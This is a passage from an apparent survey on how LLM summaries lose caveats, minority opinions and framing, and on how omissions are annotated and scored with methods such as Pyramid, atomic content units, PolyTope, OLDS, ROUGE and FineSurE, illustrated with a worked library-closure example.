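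Grawitch is right that the study can't separate exaggeration from fair inference, because Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broad claims were warranted. They accept that such claims sometimes are. But abstracts may be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an LLM rate how strongly papers stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the abstracts tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections. In those fields, a summary that makes stronger claims than the abstract would tend to differ even more from the discussion section.

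Caveats may also be disappearing from the abstracts. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning papers after LLMs came into use, while assertive words stayed about as common. LLM-assisted writing could explain this, though the comparison doesn't prove it.

Writers also cannot count on readers to infer the omitted limits. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and LLMs differ in how they interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

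### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on current models. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the paper itself with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear, but one article is too small a sample to support a conclusion.

The closest large study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examined certainty instead of scope. It used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether a source or its rewritten version stated the main finding with more certainty. On single sentences, the model's judgements matched the consensus of human raters better than the average rater's did.

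Five models, mostly small versions of recent ones, then summarised, paraphrased and simplified 500 academic abstracts. Of the claims that remained in the new texts, 15% to 25% changed in certainty, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues call this initial evidence because they haven't fully validated the judge on whole documents.

Larger models differed in how often they changed the certainty of single scientific findings when rewriting them as news. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 49.9% of findings, and Claude Opus 4.7 raised it for 31.7%. GPT-5.4 raised it for only 15.1% and lowered it for about 31%.

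The two studies also reached different conclusions about lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low temperature because the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at temperature 0, most of it towards greater certainty. Adding instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40% of rewrites still changed it.

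The newest GPT models can be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%. Two PhD students who checked its work against the full papers found that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications they checked were redundant.

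When asked only to polish the paragraph, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had. Summarizing seems closer to polishing than to checking claims, so a request for a summary may not lead models to add extra qualifications either, but Liao and colleagues didn't test summaries.

### Minority opinions

Dissent also limits a claim, because it shows how far people agree. All three library summaries include the 6–3 vote, so a reader knows that some councillors objected. None includes F5, the fact that two of the three councillors who objected represent the library's ward.

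Most research on the loss of minority views uses reviews. In *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) scored sentences from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive) and compared each summary's average with the average of its source reviews. Summarisers tended to exaggerate the majority view. One summary of hiking boot reviews was entirely positive. After the researchers trained the model to match the reviews' average, its summary included "Some reports of blisters after a few months of use."

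The average gap between summary and source fell from 0.178 to 0.153 after this training, compared with 0.175 for GPT-4 and 0.141 for human summaries. The human summaries are a slightly odd benchmark because they came from professional review sites and had separate sections for pros and cons. An average can also hide the loss of a particular complaint, since a summary that replaced the blisters with a mild complaint about the price could score just as well.

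The same researchers tested sets of political news articles, scored from liberal to conservative. GPT-4's gap on these was 0.213, larger than the 0.152 for human summaries, so the problem is not limited to shopping.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem comes from making the model reconcile opinions while it writes. They used film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where critics directly contradicted each other about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of films. In their alternative, an LLM first records each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing. A formula then finds the overall description that disagrees least with the critics as a group, and a model writes the summary only after that. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 1 to 10 on how clearly they showed disagreement.

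| Model | Opinions merged during writing | Opinions merged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Merging beforehand greatly improved the small Llama models' scores, hardly changed Qwen's and lowered GPT-5's. For a strong model, a good prompt may be enough. But the "during writing" column comes from a prompt designed to combine many texts, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 handles a plain request.

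The merging formula can also erase the minority view. Suppose six critics liked a plot and three didn't. Calling the plot good contradicts three critics, and calling it bad contradicts six. If the method simply adds up these disagreements, the summary will reflect only the majority view, which Aghaebe and colleagues want to avoid.

Summaries of public opinion show the same pattern. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one of them about tariffs, and asked participants whether they held a minority view. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. Some gap is expected, because even a summary that gave each view space in proportion to its support would give less space to rare views.

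### Framing in news summaries

Including some facts and leaving out others can also change how a reader interprets an event, which communication researchers call framing. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied 15,499 one-sentence summaries generated by 27 systems from BBC articles. For one article, the human summary reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages in South Africa had contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. A system's summary left out the study and the species and conveyed only alarm, describing "a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals".

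Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. A linguist labelled 320 summaries as a check, and judged 77.8% of those the models had called framed to be framed, along with 16.3% of those they had not. The framing rate for a set of summaries $S$ uses these shares as weights:

$$FR(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} w_s, \qquad w_s = \begin{cases} 0.778 & \text{if the models voted "framed"} \\ 0.163 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

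If the models classify half of a system's summaries as framed, its rate is about 47%. The rate can only range from 16.3% to 77.8%, so the differences between systems look smaller than in the raw votes.

Human summaries were framed about 53% of the time for political news and 31% for health and science. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, often exceeded both figures, though these models are now old. The "framed" label covers loaded wording as well as omission, so the study doesn't show how much of the framing came from omission.

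It also labels the summary's slant but doesn't account for the article's. A neutral summary of an openly critical article also fails to preserve the article's slant. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), experts who compared news summaries faulted some for weakening or omitting the article's moral framing, or for leaving out key quotations.

### When the headline is enough

A short summary should arguably favour the headline and the majority, because space is limited and most readers want the main point. A summary that gives three dissenters as much room as six supporters misrepresents the vote. In a small test by Liao and colleagues, people also found the heavily qualified paragraphs harder to read. Even the context prompt in the financial study limited caveats to those that would materially change the interpretation, and discouraged mechanically including both good and bad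 news.

This reply is right when the missing qualifier wouldn't change what the reader believes or does. If 2 of 100 buyers dislike a boot's colour, a shopper loses little by not hearing about it. If 2 of 100 report that the sole came off on a descent, the shopper needs to know. Under Lei and colleagues' proportional standard, the two complaints would get equal weight. The standard works well for questions about what a group thinks but badly for questions about risk.

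The source of an objection can matter more than the number of people who make it. For example, only three of nine councillors might vote against closing a library, but two of them represent the residents who will lose it. A report on the council's decision can leave out that detail, but a briefing on whether the closure will meet resistance has to include it.

For conditions, the choice is often easier than the reply suggests, because a writer with no room for the condition can leave out the claim too. Summary A doesn't mention the saving, so it doesn't mislead anyone about it. The writer can also change a word. "Closure could save £90,000 a year" is exactly as long as the sentence in summary B, and although it leaves out the sale, the finance officer can see from "could" that the money isn't certain.

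## How people annotate what a summary leaves out

Every omission rate in the earlier sections depends on someone's decision about what a summary should have contained. The simplest way to collect such decisions is to have people rate a summary's coverage from 1 to 5, but a rating doesn't identify the missing content, and raters often disagree. In most of the more detailed schemes, someone lists the content that belongs in the summary, and annotators then check the summary for each item.

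### The Pyramid method

Good writers choose different content when they summarise the same source, so a machine summary's score can depend heavily on which human summary it is compared with. To address this, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) introduced the Pyramid method, which uses several reference summaries. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) gives a fuller account and defines the two versions of the score described here.

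An annotator reads the reference summaries side by side and looks for information that recurs. Each piece becomes a content unit, which can be as short as a modifier but no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of reference summaries that contain it. In one set of six summaries about an industrial espionage case, all six conveyed that José Ignacio López had left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Only three gave the date, March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3. Usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in just one, so the units form a pyramid when stacked by weight.

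To score a new summary, an annotator marks the units it expresses and adds up their weights. Let $T_i$ be the set of units with weight $i$, and $D_i$ the number of those units in the new summary. The total is $D = \sum_i i \times D_i$, and the score is $D/\text{Max}$, where Max is the largest total possible with $X$ units:

$$\text{Max} = \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} i \times |T_i| + j \times \left(X - \sum_{i=j+1}^{n} |T_i|\right)$$

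Here $n$ is the highest weight, and $j$ is the weight of the last unit chosen when $X$ units are chosen from the highest weight down. In the original score, $X$ is the number of units in the new summary, which makes the score similar to precision. In the modified score, $X$ is the average number of units in the reference summaries, which makes it similar to recall.

Suppose four people summarise the library notice. The first includes F1 to F4, the second F1, F2 and F3, the third F1, F3 and F5, and the fourth F1, F2 and F6. The weights of F1 to F6 are then 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The four summaries average 3.25 units, which rounds to 3.

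| Summary | Facts conveyed | Total weight | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F1, F2 | 7 | 7/7 | 7/10 |
| B | F1, F2, F3 | 10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| C | F1, F2, F6 | 8 | 8/10 | 8/10 |

Summary A gets a perfect original score because its two units weigh 7 together, and no other pair weighs more. The original score doesn't penalize A for including only two facts. The modified score does, because it compares A's weight with that of the best three units, which is 10. Nenkova and colleagues don't give a rounding rule, but rounding makes little difference here. Without it, the maximum is 10.25 and the modified scores are 0.68, 0.98 and 0.78.

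B scores higher than C on both versions because three of the four writers mentioned the saving and only one mentioned the residents without a car. It does so even though B drops the condition on the saving and C supplies the consequence for those residents. A more careful writer with room for three facts would also get 8/10, the same as C, for leaving out the repair bill to keep the saving together with its condition (F1, F3 and F4).

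The score adds up the units as if they were independent, so it can't reflect that F3 is misleading without F4. An annotator can't combine the saving and its condition into one unit, because the method defines units by what the summaries share, and the second and third writers mentioned only the saving.

In the method's defence, it measures agreement among writers, and a fact that three of four good writers left out probably isn't essential for a general reader. The annotation is also more informative than the score, because it lists F4 among the units B lacks. Still, a low weight is weak evidence that a fact is unimportant. Nenkova and colleagues cite a study in which van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of one text and found that additional writers kept contributing new content. With four other writers, F6 might have appeared in two summaries or in none.

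Using several references makes the scores much more stable. Nenkova and colleagues collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles and compared results from pyramids built from nine references with results from pyramids built from fewer. With a single reference, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on the reference. Comparisons of two summaries based on a single reference were wrong 35% of the time, either about which summary was better or about whether they differed at all. The error rate fell to 14% with four references and 10% with five, so the researchers recommend using four or five.

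At the 2005 Document Understanding Conference, a US government evaluation of summarisers, pairs of volunteers matched the same summaries to pyramids of 88 to 171 units. Their agreement on which units were present was between 0.49 and 0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet their scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.95. Two annotators can find different units in a summary and still arrive at similar totals, so the total is more reliable than the list of missing units.

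### Atomic content units

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the work so that crowd workers could do the matching. They used one reference summary per source and wrote the units themselves. Each atomic content unit contains one fact plus the minimum context a reader needs to understand it. Crowd workers then decided whether a machine summary contained each unit. The score is the share of units present, all counted equally:

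$$f(s, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of units from the reference and $\mathcal{A}_s$ is the subset that summary $s$ contains. If each key fact in the library example is one unit, the scores depend on which of the four writers supplies the reference.

| Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writer (F1, F2, F3, F4) | 2/4 | 3/4 | 2/4 |
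| Second writer (F1, F2, F3) | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Third writer (F1, F3, F5) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fourth writer (F1, F2, F6) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

C ties for last when scored against three of the writers and gets a full score against the fourth. Omitting the condition lowers B's score against the first writer by a quarter, more than it would in the four-writer pyramid, but doesn't lower its score against the other writers.

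Crowd workers agreed well on the matching, with an alpha of 0.75. When workers from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5, agreement was only 0.22 to 0.35. Agreement was lowest when they compared the summary with the source to rate how well it covered the important information, the task closest to looking for omissions.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also collected ratings of the same summaries from people who hadn't seen the source. Across 12 summarisation systems, these ratings correlated at 0.93 with the coverage ratings. People who haven't read the source can't know what a summary left out, so the coverage ratings must have depended largely on something else. Summary length is a likely candidate, since it correlated with the coverage ratings at 0.88.

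The two kinds of annotation can therefore give opposite results. On 100 news articles, GPT-3 had the highest coverage rating of four systems (3.76 out of 5) but contained the smallest share of the reference's units (27%). The human reference summaries had the lowest coverage rating of all, 2.94. Part of the conflict may come from the references, because GPT-3 could have included important facts that the reference writer left out, and the unit score doesn't count those.

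The high agreement also applies only to the second step. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that different people would write different units from the same reference, but argue that this is fair because every system is scored against the same list. That argument is reasonable for ranking systems but works less well for counting omissions, because the number of missing facts depends on how finely someone split the reference.

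Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *QAPyramid*, tried to split reference summaries into units more systematically. Crowd workers wrote questions and answers about each verb in a reference, such as who did what, and when. Other workers then checked whether a machine summary conveyed each answer. In one example, the reference credits a British firm with developing a vaccine, while the machine summary says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The machine summary gets no credit for this fact under atomic content units, but under the question method it gets credit for what was developed, though not for who developed it.

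The references yielded an average of 17 question–answer pairs, compared with 11 atomic units. In 21% of cases, a summary conveyed some but not all of the pairs for a verb. Agreement on whether a summary conveyed a pair was 0.74, about the same as for atomic units, so the finer division didn't make the judgement harder.

The questions cover what happens around each verb but were not designed to cover relations between clauses. In the third sentence of the notice, "save" and "sold" would each get questions, but "provided that" might get none. A summary that reported the saving and the sale as two separate plans could then get nearly full marks.

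Both schemes can also adjust the score for length, so that a summary can't do well just by including everything:

$$\tilde{f} = e^{\min\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)} \times f$$

Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and $\alpha$ is a constant unrelated to the measure of agreement. Zhang and colleagues set it to 6, so a summary twice as long as its reference keeps 85% of its score. They discount repeated text separately. The adjustment is sensible, but it can discourage caveats. If the reference doesn't mention the December condition, a summary that includes it gains nothing and may score slightly lower because of the eight extra words.

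### Omission as a type of error

*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents PolyTope, an annotation scheme that does not use reference summaries. An annotator reads the source and the summary together, marks each error, and assigns it one of eight types. These include omission, which means that a key point is missing, as well as unnecessary additions, inaccuracies and repetition. The annotator also records which part of a sentence the error affects, and a fixed table then determines how serious the error is.

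For omissions, a missing subject, object, predicate, number, time or whole sentence is critical and costs 10 points. A missing place, name or attribute is major and costs 5. A missing function word, such as "of" or "if", is minor and costs 1. The score is

$$\text{Score} = \left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{minor}} + 5N_{\text{major}} + 10N_{\text{critical}}}{\text{number of words}}\right) \times 100$$

where each $N$ is a count of errors. The fixed table is meant to stop annotators from applying their own ideas of severity, but the choice of label leaves a lot of room for them. Summary B has 23 words and lacks the December condition. PolyTope has no label for a subordinate clause. An annotator who records a missing time gives B a score of 57, and one who records a missing attribute gives it 78. One who doesn't think the condition is a key point gives it 100, if B has no other errors.

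The table also bases severity on grammar, which is a poor guide to meaning. Words such as "if" and "may" are often all that qualifies a claim, so a scheme that rates missing function words as minor will tend to underrate lost caveats.

Huang and colleagues used PolyTope to annotate summaries of 150 news articles by ten systems, all now very old. The number of omissions ranged from 329 for an early neural model to 115 for BART, a 2019 model and the best of the ten. Annotators appear to have rarely marked a lost modifier. For the program that copies an article's first three sentences, they recorded 196 omissions and 192 critical errors of all types. Losing an attribute counts as a major error, which is less serious than a critical one, so nearly all of the omissions were probably whole sentences or core parts of sentences. The other three programs that copy sentences show the same pattern.

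Agreement between annotators, measured as a correlation, was 0.86 on 20 documents. As with the Pyramid scores, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that two annotators marked the same omissions.

### Labels from shared words

Zou and colleagues built OLDS, a dataset with omission labels for more than 200,000 machine summaries of conversations, including everyday chats, emails, meetings and customer-service exchanges. There were too many summaries for people to annotate by hand, so a program produced the labels and people checked a sample. Each label applies to an utterance, meaning one speaker's turn, and is based on a single reference summary.

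The program first picks utterances from the conversation one at a time to maximise their word overlap with the reference summary, which gives a set $G$. It does the same with the machine summary to get a set $C$.

The program then labels every utterance in $G$ but not in $C$ as an omission. An utterance in both sets can still contain something the machine summary lacks, so the program also compares words, ignoring grammatical endings and very common words. In the conversation about May, Karen mentions "a friend who's a psychologist". Both summaries include "friend", but only the reference includes "psychologist", so the program labels the utterance as an omission.

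Finally, the program removes duplicates. If several utterances have exactly the same omitted words, it keeps only the earliest.

The omission rate compares the number of omitted words with the number the machine summary could have included:

$$\text{OmissionRate} = \frac{\sum_{u \in O} |W^u|}{\sum_{u \in G} |W_G^u|}$$

Here $O$ is the final set of omitted utterances, $W_G^u$ is the set of words that utterance $u$ shares with the reference, and $W^u$ is the subset of those words missing from the machine summary.

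Three annotators checked the labels for 200 summaries from each of the five kinds of conversation. They were to reject a set of labels if it missed a critical utterance or included a redundant or uninformative one. They accepted 95.4% of the sets on average, with a kappa of 0.653 (kappa, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). But approving labels is easier than producing them. Acceptance was highest, at 98.5%, for meetings, which were by far the longest sources, so a missing utterance would be hardest to notice in them.

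At least 70% of the summaries by pretrained models had an omission, and almost 90% did for meetings and customer service. These models (BART, T5 and Pegasus) date from around 2020, so the figures don't describe current systems. The test is also strict, since even one missing word, such as "psychologist", counts as an omission.

Zou and colleagues then trained BART and T5 to rewrite the summaries. The new summaries were much closer to the references when the input marked the utterances that the first draft had omitted than when the same conversation was unmarked. On two of the datasets, a small T5 model given marked input outperformed the original summaries of the much larger BART. These results are also from older models, and Zou and colleagues describe them as an upper bound. The labels are derived from the reference, so they mark where the reference's words came from, and the evaluation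 then measures similarity to that same reference. Marking wrong utterances hurt the summaries more than leaving right ones unmarked.

Labels built on shared words go wrong when a summary uses different ones. If a machine summary has "therapist" instead of "psychologist", the program treats the fact as missing. The opposite failure matters more for implicit content. Suppose the library reference is:

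> The council will close Mill Street library, leaving residents without a car stranded.

The first sentence of the notice shares five content words with this reference: "council", "close", "Mill", "Street" and "library". "Residents", "car" and "stranded" don't appear in the notice, so the program can't match them to any sentence. Summary A contains all five shared words, so its omission rate is 0/5, although it lacks half of what the reference conveys.

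Now suppose the reference gives only the premise:

> The council will close Mill Street library, and the bus was withdrawn in March.

The last sentence of the notice now shares "bus", "withdrawn" and "March" with the reference. Summary A has none of these words, so its omission rate is 3/8. Summary A gets a worse score when the reference writer copies a detail than when the writer infers what the detail means for residents. The label checkers could in principle have caught such cases, but they could only accept or reject a set of utterances, and a point that comes from several utterances has no single one to label.

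### Disagreement about importance

Annotators agree most when they are given the key facts to look for. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), annotators matched a given list of key facts to summary sentences with a kappa of 0.86. To help them, the software highlighted the most similar sentences, and they could consult at least three LLMs in difficult cases.

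*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, treats the human-written minutes as the authority on what is important. For each fact in the machine's minutes, annotators decide whether the writer of the human version thought it was worth recording. More detail about a point in the human minutes counts as important, but a point missing from them never does. This rule should make annotators more consistent, but only because that one writer has already made the difficult decision about what is important.

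A specific question can also help annotators agree on what matters. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), people labelled the importance of claims in answers to questions. When two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, all three sets of labels agreed on importance for 96% of them. Summaries usually aren't written to answer a specific question. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the experts who rated content for the salience maps described earlier agreed fairly well on meetings but very little on astrophysics papers, even though the rating scale was reasonably clear. A 2 meant the expert would include the information if there was room, and a 4 meant they would definitely include it.

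Some sources leave more room for disagreement about what a summary should include. *PreSumm* (2025) describes a model that predicts, from the source alone, how well systems will summarise it. Its predictions also correlated with how much the human reference summaries had in common. Reporting agreement separately for easy and difficult sources would therefore be useful, since an omission means less where people don't agree on what to include.

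The 2026 comparison of human and machine summaries by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues used a rating scale that explicitly mentions secondary content. A summary gets 3 out of 5 for informativeness if it has the most important points but lacks several secondary details. To get a 5, it must not omit anything "that would change the reader's understanding". B couldn't get a 5, because knowing about the December condition changes how a reader understands the saving. This is a better standard for caveats than counting how many writers mentioned them. But it still produces a single number, and judging by the 2022 experiment, such numbers can depend on what raters like as well as on what is missing.

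### Disagreement about granularity

People can also agree on which content matters but split it into facts differently. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (*Dissecting Atomic Facts*, 2025) wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into facts, including rules for conditions and for phrases joined by "and". Two people who annotated the same three documents still split these conditions and phrases differently, and they differed on whether to repeat a condition in every fact it applies to. The LLMs in the study often merged separate facts or left out conditions.

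How annotators divide content into facts can decide whether a misleading summary gets credit. The first writer's summary of the library notice contains F1 to F4. If the saving and its condition count as two facts, B conveys three of the four and A conveys two. If they count as one fact, A and B each convey two of three, and B gets no credit for stating the saving without its condition.

Other researchers report much better agreement. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators split chatbot replies into claims, and their lists matched with an average F1 of 0.86. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), agreement on splitting statements from health videos was 92%. The VISTA annotators edited a list that a program had drafted, so they all had the same starting point. Schmidt and colleagues had only three doubly annotated documents, and administrative rules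 probably contain more conditions than most texts. None of the three studies used summaries, so it is hard to tell which result would apply to them.

*VeriFact* (2025) addresses lost conditions more directly. Its researchers noticed that LLM-extracted lists of facts often lack the words that connect one fact to another, such as "afterward" or "due to". A program therefore finds wording in the original text that is missing from all the extracted facts. Annotators check whether that wording expresses a relation of time or contingency, and if it does, they mark a missing fact. They also specify how a fact is incomplete, which the researchers found improved agreement. If the list of facts from the library notice had lost "provided that", this procedure should catch it.

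### Disagreement about inference

Annotators also have to decide whether a summary conveys a point that its reader must infer. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to count an answer as present if it could be inferred from the summary. They also showed annotators the reference to clarify pronouns and names, so annotators may have credited some summaries with points that a reader without the reference could not infer.

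Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, address a similar problem in the opposite direction, when annotators check whether a source supports a summary. In their scheme, a summary sentence is explicitly supported if the source implies it and contains an equivalent of each event, relation and state in it. It is implicitly supported if the source implies it but lacks an equivalent for some of these. It is "out-dependent" if it follows from the source only with outside knowledge. For example, one source reports that Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary reports that he won the Masters six times. This follows only if the reader knows that the jacket is the prize for winning the Masters.

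About 9% of model-written sentences were out-dependent. F6 would probably belong in this group because it relies on everyday knowledge. To apply the label, annotators must cite a reliable web page for the outside knowledge, which is easy for facts about golf but a little awkward for common sense.

A sentence can also have more than one reasonable reading. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that mentions "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is accurate if Brexit is a separate item, but not if Trump commented on both. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues identify 16 types of ambiguity and recommend setting ambiguous summaries aside before judging the rest, while Ding and colleagues keep every plausible label.

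Nobody seems to have adapted these labels to omissions, though it would be fairly simple. For each key fact, an annotator could record whether the summary states it, implies it, or conveys it only to readers with certain background knowledge. For F6, a summary that mentions the closure and the lost bus would then get a different label from one that mentions only the closure.

In the nearest existing scheme, which is for hospital notes, annotators label whether a summary covers each source sentence directly, indirectly or not at all. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians independently label 300 sentences from 15 hospital stays. Their weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more, was 0.647. GPT-5-mini, which labeled the full dataset, agreed less with the clinicians (0.454 and 0.414). The "indirectly" label lets the clinicians record partial coverage, but because each label applies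 to one source sentence, they cannot record that a summary omits a conclusion drawn from several.

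## Scoring a summary against a list of key facts

Automatic completeness scoring follows the same steps that Pyramid annotators carry out by hand. A program obtains a list of what the summary should convey, decides which items it does convey, and calculates the share conveyed. LLMs now do the matching about as consistently as people do, so the list is usually the weaker part. If a point is missing from the list, the score doesn't penalize a summary for omitting it.

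### Word overlap

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, was for years the standard automatic score for summaries. Its recall version simply uses the wording of a reference summary as the list:

$$\text{ROUGE-}n \text{ recall} = \frac{\text{number of the reference's } n\text{-word sequences that also occur in the summary}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

It counts single words when $n = 1$ and pairs of words when $n = 2$. Suppose the whole reference is the ten-word sentence F6, "Residents without a car lose practical access to a library".

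| Summary | Single-word recall |
|---|---|
| "Anyone who can't drive will be cut off from borrowing books." | 0/10 |
| "Residents with a car lose practical access to a library." | 9/10 |
| "The nearest other library is four miles away. The bus that linked the two was withdrawn in March." | 1/10 |

The first is a fair paraphrase but scores zero, while the second reverses the meaning and scores nearly full marks. Most readers who knew about the closure would infer F6 from the third, but the only word it shares with the reference is "library".

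In a test by Song and colleagues on 2,500 news summaries, the single-word version of ROUGE had a correlation of 0.48 with human completeness scores. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, found correlations of only 0.00 to 0.36 across five kinds of English text. These lower correlations may not be due entirely to word matching. The human scores in the first test used key facts from the same reference summaries that ROUGE used, while the key facts in the second came from the sources, so a summary could cover the list well and still differ from the reference.

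### FineSurE

FineSurE (Song et al., 2024) replaces word matching with two prompts to an LLM. The first splits a reference summary into at most 16 key facts and is needed only when no person has already listed them. Nine examples in the prompt show how finely to split. For instance, "a runner set off from Dartmoor" and "he set off in July 2013" are separate facts.

The second prompt contains the list and the summary, with the summary's sentences numbered. For each key fact, the LLM answers whether a reader could infer it from the summary and, if so, gives the numbers of the relevant sentences. If $K$ is the set of key facts, $S$ the set of summary sentences, and $E$ the set of matched pairs of a fact $k$ and a sentence $s$, the scores are

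$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|\{k : (k,s) \in E\}|}{|K|} \qquad\qquad \text{conciseness} = \frac{|\{s : (k,s) \in E\}|}{|S|}$$

Completeness is the share of key facts that match at least one summary sentence, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that match at least one key fact.

To test the method, Song and colleagues used summaries that 25 systems had written of news articles. Earlier researchers had listed key facts and recorded which ones each summary conveyed. GPT-4 Turbo matched the key facts to the summaries. Song and colleagues compared the method with G-Eval, which has GPT-4 rate the whole summary. They used G-Eval's coherence rating because it doesn't rate completeness.

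| Method | Correlation with human completeness, by summary | Rank correlation, by system |
|---|---|---|
| FineSurE, human-written list | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| FineSurE, machine-written list | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE, single words | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| G-Eval | 0.31 | 0.91 |

G-Eval ranked the systems nearly as well as FineSurE did, so someone who only wants to know which system omits least may not need a list of key facts. A list helps much more with individual summaries. In one example, human annotators found eight of ten key facts in a summary, FineSurE found seven, and a version of G-Eval rewritten to rate completeness gave it 2 out of 5. The annotators and FineSurE disagreed on "Prosecutors say there is evidence", which FineSurE marked as missing. FineSurE was arguably right, because the summary mentions DNA evidence but no prosecutors.

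FineSurE's labels for individual facts agreed with the human labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, compared with 0.66 among the human annotators.

These are good results for matching, but they don't test the quality of the list, because the human scores used the same human-written list. The machine-written list also came from the same reference summaries, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.57 mostly reflects how GPT-4 split those summaries into facts. The correlation also varied by model, from 0.76 with Llama 3 70B to 0.44 with a version of Mixtral. All of these models are old now, and Song and colleagues tested only news.

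### The library summaries

The next table scores the three library summaries against two lists. The first has all six key facts. The second leaves out F6, as an extractor might if it went through the notice sentence by sentence and kept only what each sentence states.

| List | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 to F6 | Completeness | 2/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| F1 to F6 | Conciseness | 2/2 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
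| F1 to F5 | Completeness | 2/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| F1 to F5 | Conciseness | 2/2 | 3/3 | 2/3 |

With six facts on the list, B and C tie because each covers one more fact than A, even though B states the saving without its condition and C tells residents something they need to know. With five facts, C scores lower than B on completeness. It also scores lower than A on conciseness, because its sentence about residents without a car no longer matches any fact on the list and counts as padding.

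An extractor might also list the distance and the lost bus as separate facts, for a total of seven. C would then score 2/7. A summary that added those two facts to A would score 4/7, twice as much as C, even though the reader would have to work out what they mean.

Conciseness is also easy to manipulate because it counts sentences. Joining C's last two sentences with "and" leaves two sentences that each match a fact, which raises C's conciseness on the five-fact list from 2/3 to 2/2.

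### Training a model on the scores

Small differences like these have larger effects if someone trains a model on them. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) fine-tuned three open models on FineSurE scores. For each document, they took 15 candidate summaries, ranked them mainly by the sum of completeness and conciseness, and trained each model to give higher-ranked summaries a higher probability.

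On the five-fact list, A's sum is 1.40, B's is 1.60 and C's is 1.07. A model trained on this ranking would learn that including an accurate, useful inference is worse than leaving it out. On the six-fact list, B and C tie at 1.50 and A gets 1.33. Liu, Ding and Henao warn that if the scorer misses some aspect of quality, a model may overfit to its incomplete scores.

The scores track differences that people can also see. The training also taught the models to write a more complete, more concise or balanced summary on request. Five annotators then compared pairs of summaries that had the same number of sentences but were written under different requests, and they picked the one meant to be more complete 85% of the time.

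Liu, Ding and Henao also argue that there is a trade-off between completeness and conciseness. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to prioritise completeness, it scored 0.73 on completeness and 0.52 on conciseness. When they asked for conciseness instead, it scored 0.57 on completeness and 0.76 on conciseness. This is decent evidence, but their other evidence is weaker. From 13,348 existing summaries, they kept those with at least one score above a threshold and correlated the two scores. The correlation was −0.04 at a threshold of 0.5 and −0.85 at 0.9.

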